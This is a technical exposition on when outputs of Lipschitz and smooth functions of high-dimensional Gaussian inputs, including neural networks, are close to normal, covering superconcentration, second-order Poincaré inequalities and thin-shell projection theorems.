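For a network, the constant L may come from a few unusually steep places, so a sharper bound uses average steepness. Consider the set of inputs where f is at most t, which has probability p, and enlarge it by a tiny distance. The rate at which its probability grows is its boundary measure, which equals the density of f(x) at t times the mean length of the gradient over inputs whose output is t. By the isoperimetric inequality, the boundary measure is at least φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so we can replace L in the density bound with the mean gradient length at that output. Cianchi, Musil and Pick (2020), in *On the existence of extremals for Moser type inequalities in Gauss space*, use this relation to study Ehrhard symmetrization, which replaces f(x) with T(x₁). This preserves the distribution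 of the output and never raises the mean squared length of the gradient. That mean stays the same only if f was already a monotone function of one direction in the input space.

The lower bound on the density can be loose. For example, the gradient of ‖x‖ has length 1 away from the origin, so the bound at the median is 0.40, but the true density there is about 0.56 in high dimensions. The density is higher because, in high dimensions, a ball of probability 1/2 has about √2 times the boundary measure of a half-space of the same probability.

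### Every increasing map occurs

If T never decreases and has slope at most L, then the function f(x) = T(x₁) has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, and its output is T(Z). This works for every d, so the set of distributions that functions with constant L can produce is the same in every dimension. High dimension makes the spread of f small compared with the distances between inputs, but it does not restrict the shape of its distribution.

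There are many such distributions. Bobkov (2017), in *On Isoperimetric Functions of Probability Measures Having Log-Concave Densities*, considers symmetric distributions on the line whose densities have a concave logarithm. For these, the density as a function of the percentile p can be any positive concave function that is symmetric about 1/2. If that function is at least φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) at every p, the distribution is the output distribution of some function with L = 1. Bobkov's 2002 paper gives another family of outputs with L = 1, obtained by multiplying the standard normal density by any function with a concave logarithm and rescaling to total probability 1. This family includes the distribution of Z restricted to any interval, however short.

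The normal distribution is the most spread out in the sense that, as Bobkov proves, the mean of Ψ(f(x) − E f) is at most the mean of Ψ(LZ) for every convex function Ψ. But among functions with L = 1, a normal output does not have the greatest chance of exceeding its mean by 1 or more. For the coordinate x₁, that chance is 15.9 percent. Because of the increasing map, Bobkov only has to search among increasing functions of one variable, and the best is a coordinate with a cap, min(x₁, 0.90). The cap lowers the mean to −0.10, so the output exceeds its mean by 1 whenever it reaches the cap, which happens 18.4 percent of the time. This function is a single ReLU unit, 0.90 − ReLU(0.90 − x₁), and its histogram has a spike at 0.90.

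### Three outputs that are not normal

Φ(x₁), the normal distribution function applied to one coordinate, is uniform between 0 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is the maximum of the standard normal density, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Chatterjee (2007), in *Fluctuations of eigenvalues and second order Poincaré inequalities*, uses this map to apply a theory built for Gaussian variables to uniform ones. In 10,000 dimensions, Φ(x₁) satisfies every concentration inequality in the previous section, but its distribution is at total variation distance 0.20 from the normal with the same mean and variance. When Φ(x₁) is multiplied by √(2π), so that L = 1, its density is 0.40 at every percentile, which equals the lower bound at the median and exceeds it everywhere else.

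The absolute value |x₁| has L = 1 and follows the half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve with its height doubled. A ReLU network with two hidden units computes it, as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). Its mean is 0.80 and its standard deviation 0.60. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation would be negative 9 percent of the time, and |x₁| never is. Here f falls and then rises, while the corresponding T only rises:

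T(z) = Φ⁻¹((1 + Φ(z))/2).

Its slope is about 0.63 at the median and approaches 1 only for large z.

Both functions depend on only one coordinate, but the output of a function that treats all coordinates alike need not become normal as d grows either. One example is the maximum of the d coordinates. It has L = 1 because changing x to y changes the largest coordinate by at most the largest change in any coordinate, which is at most ‖x − y‖. Networks compute such maxima in their max-pooling layers.

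Its distribution function is Φ(t)^d. To find the limiting shape, choose the level t_d that one coordinate on average exceeds, so that 1 − Φ(t_d) = 1/d. This level grows like √(2 ln d). Far out in the tail, raising the level by u/t_d reduces the chance of exceeding it by a factor of about e^(−u), so

P(max ≤ t_d + u/t_d) ≈ (1 − e^(−u)/d)^d → exp(−e^(−u)).

The limit is the Gumbel distribution, which has a short left tail, a long right tail and a variance of π²/6. Dividing by t_d² ≈ 2 ln d gives a variance of about π²/(12 ln d) for the maximum. With a million coordinates, the maximum has a mean near 4.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.24.

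This output becomes less normal as the number of coordinates d grows. Its skewness, a measure of asymmetry that is 0 for a normal distribution, is 0.14 for the larger of two coordinates and rises towards 1.14, the value for the Gumbel distribution. Measured in standard deviations, its upper tail also becomes heavier than a normal one. A Gumbel variable exceeds its mean by five standard deviations about 0.09 percent of the time, more than 3,000 times as often as a normal variable does. The concentration theorem still holds for every d, but its bound depends on the deviation in units of L. For a million coordinates, five standard deviations are 1.2L, where the bound is 11 percent.

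### Why the maximum varies so little

Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys*, uses the term superconcentration for cases where the variance of a maximum of Gaussian variables is far below the classical bound, which is the largest variance of any one of the variables. Chatterjee calls superconcentration "the rule rather than the exception in interesting examples".

The explanation starts from an exact formula for the variance. Add noise to x as in Ledoux's proof, so that x_t = e^(−t) x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) x′, where x′ is an independent copy of x. For any Lipschitz f,

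Var f(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) E[∇f(x) · ∇f(x_t)] dt.

The inner product of the two gradients is at most L², and the weights e^(−t) integrate to 1, so the variance is at most L². It comes close to L² only if the gradient's length is close to L at most inputs and its direction stays nearly the same when noise is added to the input.

For f(x) = x₁, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the variance is exactly 1. For the maximum, the gradient is the unit vector of the largest coordinate. The inner product of the gradients before and after the noise is 1 if the same coordinate is still the largest, and 0 otherwise. The variance is therefore the probability that the largest coordinate stays the largest when t is random with density e^(−t). With a million coordinates, this probability is only about 6 percent, because many coordinates lie just below the largest and a little noise is enough for one of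 them to overtake it.

Chatterjee calls this instability chaos and proves that it is equivalent to superconcentration. Superconcentration implies chaos because the chance that the largest coordinate is still the largest after noise of amount t is at most the variance of the maximum divided by 1 − e^(−t). With a million coordinates and t = 0.5, each coordinate has a correlation of 0.61 with its old value, but the largest one stays largest at most about 15 percent of the time.

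The same happens for less obvious functions. Put an independent standard normal number at each point of a square grid, and take the smallest sum over all paths of n points that start at the origin and step only up or to the right. This function has L = √n, so the classical bound on its variance is n. Chatterjee shows that the variance equals the average number of points that the path with the smallest sum shares with the one that has the smallest sum after random noise is added to the grid, and that this number divided by n goes to zero as n grows. The proven gain is of order √(log n), which Chatterjee concedes is too slow to matter in practice.

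Superconcentration explains the small spread of the maximum, while the direct calculation shows its skewed shape. For a million coordinates, the increasing map T has a slope of only about 0.23 at the median. The slope increases with z, reaching about 0.7 at z = 5, and this increase produces the long right tail.

### When the variance is close to L²

Concentration does make f(x) close to normal in one case, when the variance of f(x) is at least (1 − δ)L² for a small δ.

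The proof writes T as a sum of Hermite polynomials. These are h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. For a standard normal Z, the variables h₁(Z), h₂(Z), … have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and the derivative of h_k is √k times h_(k−1). Any T with finite variance has an expansion

T(Z) = c₀ + c₁Z + c₂h₂(Z) + c₃h₃(Z) + …

Because the terms are uncorrelated, the variance of T(Z) is

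c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + …,

and by the rule for derivatives the mean of T′(Z)² is

c₁² + 2c₂² + 3c₃² + ….

The slope of T is at most L, so the second sum is at most L². By assumption, the first is at least (1 − δ)L². Subtracting gives

c₂² + 2c₃² + 3c₄² + … ≤ δL²,

and so c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + … is at most δL² as well. That last sum is the mean squared difference between T(Z) and c₀ + c₁Z, which is a normal variable. So f(x) has the distribution of a variable that lies within √δ·L of a normal one in root mean square. For a variance of 99 percent of L², the difference is at most 0.1L, about a tenth of the standard deviation. If the variance equals L², f(x) is exactly normal.

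The second sum is never smaller than the first, which proves the Gaussian Poincaré inequality for T. *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* (2026) proves the d-dimensional version in the same way and refines it for functions whose quadratic part is zero. The normal approximation also improves when c₂ = 0, as it is for any output with a symmetric distribution. Every remaining term then counts at least twice in the subtraction, so the difference is at most √(δ/2)·L.

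Two other results lead to similar conclusions. Chatterjee's 2007 paper describes Borovkov and Utev's theorem that a variable with variance 1 and a Poincaré constant close to 1 is nearly normal. The theorem applies to f(x) divided by its standard deviation, because that variable has a Poincaré constant of at most 1/(1 − δ). *Robust dimension free isoperimetry in Gaussian space* (2012) shows that a set with nearly the least possible boundary measure is close to a half-space, whatever the dimension.

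Courtade and Fathi (2020), in *Stability of the Bakry-Émery theorem on R^n*, extend the variance result to inputs with density e^(−V), where V curves upwards at least as strongly as it does for a standard Gaussian vector. If a function with L = 1 has variance v close to 1 on such inputs, then the input distribution is close to one with an independent standard normal component in some direction. The average distance that probability must be moved to reach such a distribution is at most 22√(1/v − 1), in any dimension. This bound is below 1 only when v exceeds about 0.998. They do not know whether the square root is necessary.

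### Why networks rarely meet the condition

The variance condition is demanding because it forces f to be nearly linear. Let w be the mean of the gradient of f. *Stability of Gaussian Poincaré inequalities and Heisenberg Uncertainty Principle with monimial weights* (2025) proves that the gap in the Poincaré inequality is at least half the mean of ‖∇f(x) − w‖². If the variance is at least (1 − δ)L², the gap is at most δL², so the gradient is within √(2δ)·L of w in root mean square, or 0.14L for δ = 0.01. The Hermite expansion in d dimensions also shows that f(x) is within √δ·L of the linear function E f + w·x in root mean square. A network that met the condition would therefore behave almost like a single linear unit on these inputs.

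A classifier should respond strongly to some changes in its input and ignore others, and which changes matter depends on the input. Its gradient therefore varies in direction and length from input to input, so by Chatterjee's formula the variance of its output is below L².

The ratio of variance to L² is even smaller when a function is steep only on a rare set of inputs. Suppose f(x) = x₁ up to x₁ = 2.95, and f then has slope 10 until x₁ = 3.05 and slope 1 after that. The output equals x₁ for 99.8 percent of inputs, and its variance is about 1.01, but L² is 100, so the ratio is about 1 percent. For a deep network, people often know only the product of the layers' operator norms, which can be far larger than L.

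A ratio below one half gives no information about the shape of the distribution. The variance of f(x) is then at most L²/2, so the constant E f, which is a normal variable with variance 0, is already as close to f(x) as the theorem guarantees. The table illustrates this.

| Function | Variance divided by L² | Output distribution |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | normal |
| Φ(x₁) | 0.52 | uniform |
| Length ‖x‖, large d | 0.50 | nearly normal |
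| Absolute value of x₁ | 0.36 | half-normal |
| ReLU(x₁) | 0.34 | half the probability at 0 |
| Sum of all ReLU(x_i), divided by √d, large d | 0.34 | nearly normal |
| Maximum of 1,000,000 coordinates | 0.06 | skewed, near Gumbel |

The two ReLU functions in the table have Lipschitz constant 1 and the same variance. The sum is a network with one hidden layer, and its output is nearly normal by the central limit theorem because it adds d small independent terms. The single unit depends on only one coordinate, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't determine whether an output is nearly normal. The next section gives a condition on the second derivatives of a smooth function that can show its output is nearly normal.

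## When is a smooth function of many Gaussian inputs close to normal?

The length of a standard Gaussian vector is nearly normal in high dimensions, even though length is far from a linear function. The gradient of length at x is the unit vector that points along x. In 10,000 dimensions two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the gradients at those inputs are too. The variance condition of the previous section does not cover such a function, but a theorem about second derivatives does. Roughly, the output is close to normal if a move of length 1 changes the gradient by much less than the output's standard deviation.

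### The second-order Poincaré inequality

Chatterjee proved this theorem in the paper on eigenvalue fluctuations, to show that certain sums over the eigenvalues of large random matrices are approximately normal. Let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and let f be a function with continuous second derivatives whose output has a finite fourth moment. Write σ² for the variance of f(x). The typical size of the gradient is

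κ₁ = (E‖∇f(x)‖⁴)^(1/4),

and the typical size of the Hessian, the matrix ∇²f of second derivatives, is

κ₂ = (E‖∇²f(x)‖⁴)^(1/4),

where ‖∇²f(x)‖ is the operator norm. If N is a normal variable with the same mean and variance as f(x), then the total variation distance between the two satisfies

d_TV(f(x), N) ≤ 2√5 · κ₁κ₂ / σ².

The constant 2√5 is about 4.47. Doubling f doubles κ₁ and κ₂ and quadruples σ², so the bound stays the same, as it should, since it concerns only the shape of the distribution. For a linear function the Hessian is zero, so the bound is also zero.

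The bound equals 2√5 · (κ₁/σ) · (κ₂/σ). By the ordinary Poincaré inequality, σ² is at most the mean squared length of the gradient, which is at most κ₁². So κ₁/σ is at least 1, and the bound is useful only if κ₂/σ is small.

### Stein's method and the proof

The proof rests on a characterisation of the normal distribution due to Charles Stein. If Z is standard normal, integration by parts gives E[Zφ(Z)] = E[φ′(Z)] for every smooth function φ that does not grow too fast, and no other distribution has this property. Stein's insight was that a variable W that nearly satisfies the identity must be nearly normal. To see why, take any event B and let φ solve the equation

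φ′(w) − wφ(w) = 1_B(w) − P(Z ∈ B),

where 1_B is 1 on B and 0 elsewhere. Put the random variable W in place of w and take means. The right-hand side becomes P(W ∈ B) − P(Z ∈ B), which is the quantity that the total variation distance maximises over B. The left-hand side is E[φ′(W) − Wφ(W)]. The equation has an explicit solution whose slope lies between −2 and 2, so it is enough to bound this mean for all functions φ with slopes in that range.

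Now let W = f(x), rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. As in the variance formula of the previous section, mix x with an independent copy x′ to get x_t = e^(−t) x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) x′. At t = 0, f(x_t) equals W. As t grows, f(x_t) becomes independent of W, and its mean is 0, so the mean of φ(W)f(x_t) goes from E[Wφ(W)] to 0. Computing the rate of this change with integration by parts gives

E[Wφ(W)] = E[φ′(W) T(x)], where T(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) ∇f(x) · E′[∇f(x_t)] dt,

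and E′ is the mean over x′ alone. The mean of T(x) is the variance formula again, so it equals 1. If T were 1 at every input, W would satisfy Stein's identity exactly and would be normal. (T has the same role as the total clock time in the Brownian proof of concentration.) In general,

|E[φ′(W) − Wφ(W)]| = |E[φ′(W)(1 − T(x))]| ≤ 2 E|1 − T(x)| ≤ 2 √Var T(x).

We must still show that T varies little. T is a function of a Gaussian vector, so the ordinary Poincaré inequality bounds its variance by the mean squared length of its gradient. Differentiating T produces two terms, each a Hessian multiplied by a gradient. The first has the Hessian at x and weight e^(−t). The second has the Hessian at x_t and weight e^(−2t), because x is multiplied by e^(−t) in x_t. Since x_t has the same distribution as x, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the root mean square of each product by κ₁κ₂. Integrating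 over t then bounds the root mean squares of the two terms by κ₁κ₂ and κ₁κ₂/2.

Together they give a distance of at most 3κ₁κ₂ when σ = 1. Chatterjee combined the terms less tightly and got the constant 2√5. Nourdin, Peccati and Reinert (2008), in *Second order Poincaré inequalities and CLTs on Wiener space*, lowered it to √10, about 3.16, and extended the theorem to functions of infinitely many Gaussian variables, such as functions of a whole Brownian path. The examples below use 2√5.

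### Quadratic forms and the length

Let f(x) = xᵗBx, where B is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d. Rotating the axes to line up with the eigenvectors of B does not change the distribution of x, so f(x) has the distribution of

λ₁y₁² + λ₂y₂² + … + λ_d y_d²,

with independent standard normal y_i. Each term is strongly skewed, so the sum looks normal only if many terms of similar size contribute. The theorem leads to the same condition. The Hessian is 2B at every input, with operator norm 2 max|λ_i|, the variance is 2Σλ_i², and κ₁ is at most 2.63 √(Σλ_i²). The bound is therefore at most

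11.8 · max|λ_i| / √(Σλ_i²).

Chatterjee notes that this condition is also necessary, since f(x) is approximately normal only if no eigenvalue dominates. One can check this with the excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is 0 for a normal distribution. Here it is 12Σλ_i⁴/(Σλ_i²)², which is at least 12 times the fourth power of the ratio above. Nourdin and colleagues prove a much more general result for sequences of functions whose Hermite expansions, now in all the input coordinates, contain only terms of one fixed degree, 2 or higher. If the variance tends to 1, the outputs converge to a normal distribution exactly when κ₂ goes to zero.

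The sum of products of neighbouring coordinates,

f(x) = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + x_{d−1}x_d) / √d,

is a case where the terms are not independent, because neighbouring products share a factor. Each row of its Hessian has at most two non-zero entries, each equal to 1/√d, so the operator norm is at most 2/√d. For large d, κ₁ is about √2 and σ² about 1, and the bound is about 12.6/√d, or 0.13 at d = 10,000. The usual proof that this sum is asymptotically normal treats it as a martingale, but it is hard to get a total variation bound that way.

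The gradient of the length ‖x‖ always has length 1, so κ₁ = 1. The Hessian is zero along x and 1/‖x‖ in every perpendicular direction, so κ₂ is about 1/√d. The variance is about 1/2. At d = 10,000 the bound is 4.47 × 0.01 / 0.5, or about 0.09. (Length has a kink at the origin, but rounding it off in a tiny ball makes no practical difference, since a Gaussian vector in 10,000 dimensions almost never lands there.) The true distance is about 0.0009, a hundred times smaller. The bound shrinks at the right rate, 1/√d, but its constant is so large that below about 80 dimensions the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information, although in 15 dimensions the length is already within about 0.02 of normal.

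### A network with one hidden layer

Consider a network with m hidden units, fixed weights and the smooth activation tanh:

f(x) = (tanh(w₁·x) + … + tanh(w_m·x)) / √m,

where each w_j is a vector of length 1. Let W be the matrix with rows w_j. The slope of tanh is at most 1, so the gradient of f is never longer than ‖W‖. The second derivative of tanh is at most 0.77 in size, so the Hessian's operator norm is at most 0.77‖W‖²/√m. The theorem then gives

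d_TV(f(x), N) ≤ 3.44 ‖W‖³ / (√m σ²).

The width m helps only as long as ‖W‖ stays under control, and ‖W‖ depends on how the directions w_j are arranged.

Suppose the rows are perpendicular, which requires m ≤ d. Then ‖W‖ = 1, the hidden units are independent, and σ² is the variance of tanh of a standard normal variable, about 0.394. The bound is then 8.7/√m, or 0.087 for 10,000 units. The bound is nearly as good for random directions if the width is at most comparable to the input dimension, because ‖W‖ is then at most about 2.

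If all the rows are the same vector w, then f(x) = √m · tanh(w·x), which is a function of one normal variable, and the shape of its distribution is the same at every width. Here ‖W‖ = √m and σ² = 0.394m, so the bound is 8.7 at every width. The output is far from normal, since f(x)/√m stays between −1 and 1, while a normal variable with the same variance falls outside that interval 11 percent of the time.

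Between these extremes, the bound depends on the number of distinct directions. If 10,000 units fall into 100 groups, with one direction per group and all 100 directions perpendicular, the bound is 8.7/√100 = 0.87, the same as for a network of width 100.

The input dimension also limits how small the bound can be. The squared singular values of W add up to m and at most d of them are non-zero, so ‖W‖² is at least m/d. The Poincaré inequality gives σ² ≤ ‖W‖². Together, these mean the bound above can never fall below 3.44/√d, however wide the network is. With 15 input dimensions, the number Dandi and colleagues cite for the MNIST digits, that floor is 0.89. The floor is partly a weakness of the method, but it also reflects a real limit, because a very wide network with adjustable output weights can approximate any continuous function of 15 inputs, including functions whose outputs are far from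 normal.

### Weak interaction

Chatterjee interprets the theorem in terms of influence and interaction. By the ordinary Poincaré inequality, f(x) concentrates if each coordinate has little influence on the output. If the coordinates also interact weakly, f(x) is approximately normal. The second derivative with respect to x_i and x_j measures how much a change in x_i alters the effect of x_j. The Hessian contains all of these second derivatives, and its operator norm is the largest rate at which the gradient changes as x moves in any direction.

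The Hessian's diagonal entries also contribute to the bound, since they measure how each coordinate's effect changes with its own value. For example, the function Φ(x₁) has no interaction between different coordinates, but its output is uniform. Its curvature in x₁ makes the bound 3.4, so the theorem does not imply that the output is close to normal.

A function f can have weak interactions without being close to a sum of functions of single coordinates. For example, the best approximation of that form to the sum of neighbouring products is the constant 0, because each product has mean 0 once you fix either of its factors. Chatterjee could not find any special structure that f must have when its Hessian is small, and calls the cause of the normality "quite mysterious".

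### Why the variance needs a lower bound

The Hessian must be small relative to σ, and the theorem gives no information about σ. For example, the function 0.001·x₁² has a tiny Hessian, but its output has the same skewed shape as x₁².

A network's output may not be close to normal if its units cancel. For example, if 5,000 of 10,001 tanh units have exactly the opposite directions to another 5,000, these units cancel in pairs because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). The output then depends only on the remaining unit and has the same shape as tanh of one normal variable. The Hessian is of order 1/√m, as before, but so is the standard deviation. If we used σ² = 0.394 by mistake, we would conclude that the output is nearly normal.

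A lower bound on σ² is enough. The integration-by-parts identities in *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* give the linear and quadratic parts of the Hermite expansion in terms of the mean gradient and the mean Hessian. Since the parts of the expansion are uncorrelated, σ² is at least the squared length of the mean gradient plus half the sum of the squared entries of the mean Hessian. For the length ‖x‖, the mean gradient is zero by symmetry. The mean Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by √d, so its squared entries add up to about 1. The lower bound is therefore about 1/2, as is the true variance.

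The maximum of the coordinates has a small variance, which weakens the bound even without exact cancellation. With a million coordinates, κ₁ is 1 but σ is only about 0.24, so κ₁/σ is about 4. The gradient also jumps whenever a different coordinate becomes the largest, so any smooth version that stays close to the maximum has a large κ₂.

### Networks with ReLU

The bound does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because ReLU has no second derivative at zero. Its second derivative is 0 everywhere else, so ignoring the kink and setting κ₂ = 0 would give the false conclusion that every ReLU network has exactly normal outputs. In fact, ReLU(x₁) is not normal, because it equals 0 half the time.

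All but the last step of the proof use only first derivatives, so the formula for T still holds for a ReLU network. The last step fails because T contains the gradient of f, which jumps at a kink, and the Poincaré inequality does not apply to functions with jumps. For a single ReLU unit, T jumps from 0 to 1/2 as its input rises past zero.

We can sometimes bound the variance of T directly instead. Let f be the sum of m ReLU units with perpendicular unit directions, divided by √m. Then T is the average of m independent terms between 0 and 1, one per unit, so its standard deviation is at most 1/(2√m). Since σ² is 0.34, the distance from a normal distribution is at most 2.9/√m.

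Another remedy is to round off each kink over a small width ε and apply the theorem to the smoothed network. But κ₂ is then of order 1/(ε√m), and the smoothing changes the centred output by order ε^(3/2). With the best choice of ε, the error in Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other) is of order m^(−3/10), which shrinks much more slowly than 1/√m.

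Functions whose gradient has kinks but no jumps do not have this problem. *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes* proves a version that requires only a Lipschitz gradient. If f(x) has mean 0 and its gradient has Lipschitz constant at most ε, then for small λ the mean of exp(λf(x)) differs by at most K·ε·|λ|³ from exp(λ²σ²/2), the value for a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ². Here K depends on the mean squared gradient but not on the dimension. This covers the squared ReLU, whose gradient is 2ReLU. The sum of ReLU(x_i)² over d coordinates, divided by √d, has ε = 2/√d.

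### Sharper rates and several outputs

In many applications, no one can compute the mean of the Hessian's operator norm. A common substitute for the norm's fourth power is the sum of the fourth powers of the eigenvalues, which is at least as large. For the squared length ‖x‖², every eigenvalue of the Hessian is 2, and the substitute raises κ₂ from 2 to 2d^(1/4). The bound then falls like d^(−1/4) instead of d^(−1/2), and at d = 10,000 it is about 0.9 instead of 0.09.

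Nourdin and colleagues met this problem with averages over time of a function of a random Gaussian process. After a time S they could prove an error of order S^(−1/4), but they believed that the correct order was S^(−1/2). Vidotto (2017), in *An Improved Second Order Poincaré Inequality for Functionals of Gaussian Fields*, found a way to avoid the operator norm. Writing f_i and f_ij for the first and second partial derivatives, the new bound for a standard Gaussian input is

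d_TV(f(x), N) ≤ (4/σ²) · √( Σ_{i,l} √E[(Σ_j f_ij f_lj)²] · √E[(f_i f_l)²] ).

Vidotto's bound contains only means of products of partial derivatives, which one can compute term by term. For ‖x‖² it gives about 10.5/√d, which has the right rate but a slightly worse constant than the exact operator norm gives. In the time-average problem, it gives a faster rate than the earlier bound, presumably the best possible. Bordino, Favaro and Fortini (2023), in *Non-asymptotic approximations of Gaussian neural networks via second-order Poincaré inequalities*, apply it to networks with random weights, which a later section covers.

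For several outputs at once, Nourdin and colleagues bound the Wasserstein distance to a jointly normal vector. If the k outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, their bound is 2.12 times the sum of the k values of κ₁ times the sum of the k values of κ₂. If all outputs have the same κ₁ and κ₂, the bound grows like k². With κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.01, it is 0.02 for one output, 2.1 for ten, and too large to be useful for a thousand. So even when the theorem shows that each output of a network is nearly normal, it may give no useful bound for their joint distribution. *Functional second-order Gaussian Poincaré inequalities* (2025) extends the inequality to outputs that are functions, and so have infinitely many components.

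### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Chatterjee's theorem also covers independent coordinates of the form u(z), where z is standard normal and u is a function with |u′| ≤ c₁ and |u″| ≤ c₂. The bound becomes

2√5 · (c₁c₂κ₀ + c₁³κ₁κ₂) / σ², with κ₀ = √E[Σ_i f_i(x)⁴].

The new quantity κ₀ is large if a few coordinates dominate. For coordinates that are uniform between 0 and 1, c₁ is 0.40 and c₂ is 0.24. The function f(x) = x₁ then has κ₀ = 1, so the bound is 5.2, even though κ₂ = 0. The bound should not be small here, because the output is uniform rather than normal. For the sum of all d coordinates divided by √d, κ₀ is 1/√d, so the bound is 5.2/√d, which is a form of the central limit theorem.

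One can also apply the theorem to images from a GAN by treating the map from noise to a classifier's output as one function. But κ₂ then depends on the generator's second derivatives, whereas concentration needs only a bound on the generator's Lipschitz constant.

If the inputs are Gaussian but correlated, with covariance matrix C, the bound is multiplied by ‖C‖^(3/2), which can be very large when the correlations are strong. For example, if 10,000 coordinates have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 1/2, ‖C‖ is about 5,000 and the factor is more than 350,000. Duerinckx and Gloria (2017), in *Multiscale second-order Poincaré inequalities in probability*, observe that the standard inequalities essentially require either independent inputs or Gaussian inputs whose correlations decay fast enough with distance. For more strongly correlated inputs, they treat the input as a function of hidden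 independent variables and track how far a change in each hidden variable spreads.

Louart (2026), in *A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators*, proves a bound for any independent inputs z₁, …, z_n that involves no derivatives at all, and so allows kinks and discrete inputs. Scale f to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let Δ_i be the difference between f(z) and its mean over z_i with the other inputs fixed. Let c_i be the covariance, over z_i alone, between f(z) and the value of f after fresh copies replace z₁, …, z_{i−1}. The sum of the c_i has mean 1 and takes the place of T. The Wasserstein distance between f(z) and a standard normal variable is at most

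√(2/π) · E|1 − Σc_i| + 4 Σ E|Δ_i|³.

If f(z) = z₁, where z₁ is a coin flip worth +1 or −1, the c_i sum to 1, but the second term is 4 because a single input determines the output.

The opposite case is f = |z₁ + … + z_n|/√n, centred and scaled, where each z_i is a coin flip with values −1 and +1. Each flip changes the output by an amount of order 1/√n, so the second term vanishes as n grows. But the first term does not vanish, and the limit is half-normal, like |x₁|. Whether changing z_i from −1 to +1 raises or lowers the output depends on the sign of the sum of the others, so every input interacts with all the rest. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, so the output of a ReLU network need not be close to normal even if every input has a small effect.

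Louart uses the bound to study regressions with a smooth convex loss and a quadratic penalty, where the number of coefficients can be proportional to the number of data points. Any fixed weighted sum of the fitted coefficients is approximately normal over random training sets if its variance is not too small.

*Second-order Poincaré inequalities and localization on the Poisson space* (2026) studies functions of a random scatter of points. The first derivative becomes the change in the output from adding one point, and the second derivative becomes how much adding another point changes that effect.

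Liu (2026), in *Stein Kernels and Normal Approximation for Log-Concave Bilinear Forms*, allows strong dependence among the coordinates of an input. Let x and y be independent vectors, each with an isotropic log-concave distribution, which means mean 0, identity covariance and a density whose logarithm is concave. For a matrix B with singular values s_i, the output is xᵗBy, scaled to variance 1. The squared distance to a standard normal distribution, measured as the mean squared distance one must move probability, is at most

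20 · Σs_i⁴ / (Σs_i²)².

The ratio (Σs_i²)²/Σs_i⁴ lies between 1 and the rank of B and is roughly the number of singular values that matter, so the condition is again that no single one dominates. If B is the n-dimensional identity, the distance is at most √(20/n), or 0.045 for n = 10,000. This settles a conjecture of Jiang, Lee and Vempala, given two estimates that Liu takes from a July 2026 preprint by Letwin. The proof again uses Stein's method, with a function called a Stein kernel in place of T. It relies on the form of xᵗBy and does not extend to general smooth functions of log-concave inputs.

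## Why do most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian?

The theorems of the previous section require Gaussian inputs, independent inputs or some other special structure. Much weaker assumptions are enough for linear functions. If data have identity covariance and almost all of them lie at nearly the same distance from their mean, then the projection x·θ is close to normal for most unit vectors θ. This is the general form of Bobkov's result, on which the informal argument for Gaussian outputs relies. Its proof applies concentration of measure to a function of the direction θ and does not require it of the data.

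### One coordinate of a random point on a sphere

Take a uniformly random point on the sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Its first coordinate t has a density proportional to

(1 − t²/d)^((d−3)/2)

for t between −√d and √d. In three dimensions the exponent is 0, so the density is flat. In five dimensions it is a parabola, and as d grows it approaches the bell curve exp(−t²/2). Klartag shows that the Kolmogorov distance from the standard normal is at most a constant times 1/d. Expanding the density one term further puts the distance at about 0.14/d, or 0.0014 in 100 dimensions.

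This is the Maxwell–Poincaré fact, the one-coordinate case of the limit that turns Lévy's inequality into the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. James Clerk Maxwell observed it in gases in the 19th century. If a gas has a fixed total energy, the velocities of all its particles together form a point on such a sphere, so each velocity component is nearly normal. *Entropy and a generalisation of 'Poincare's Observation'* traces the mathematical statement to Gustav Mehler, before Borel's 1914 book.

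The coordinates are not independent, since their squares must add up to d. Their nearly normal distribution comes from the geometry of the sphere. Because the sphere is unchanged by rotation, x·θ has this distribution for every unit vector θ.

### The thin-shell theorem

Real data lack the sphere's symmetry, but nearly constant length is enough. Let x be a random vector with mean 0 and identity covariance. Its mean squared length is d, so if its length is nearly constant, the length must be close to √d. The distribution has a thin shell if

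E(‖x‖/√d − 1)² ≤ ε²

for some small ε. Almost all of the probability then lies between two spheres whose radii differ by a small fraction.

Sudakov in 1978, and Diaconis and Freedman in 1984, proved that most projections of such a distribution are nearly normal. In the version that Klartag gives,

|P(x·θ ≤ s) − Φ(s)| ≤ C(√ε + d^(−1/8)) for every s,

for all unit vectors θ except a fraction of at most C·exp(−c√d), where C and c are fixed positive constants.

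Data with independent coordinates of variance 1 and bounded fourth moments lie mostly in a thin shell, because the squared length is a sum of d independent terms. The theorem also covers data whose coordinates are not independent. Diaconis and Freedman assumed only that the points in a fixed list have nearly equal lengths and that most pairs are nearly perpendicular. Meckes (2008) points out in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* that this condition is mild. At most d nonzero vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in d dimensions, but all 2^d corners of a cube centred at the origin satisfy the condition.

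A regular simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, is a more extreme example. Put its centre at the origin, scale it so that each of its d + 1 vertices has length √d, and let x be a random vertex. The covariance is the identity, and every point lies exactly on the shell, so ε = 0. In 10,000 dimensions, any two vertices are about 141 apart. Choose about half of the vertices, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest of them. This function has L = 1, but it is 0 on about half of the data and about 141 on the rest, so the data do not concentrate.

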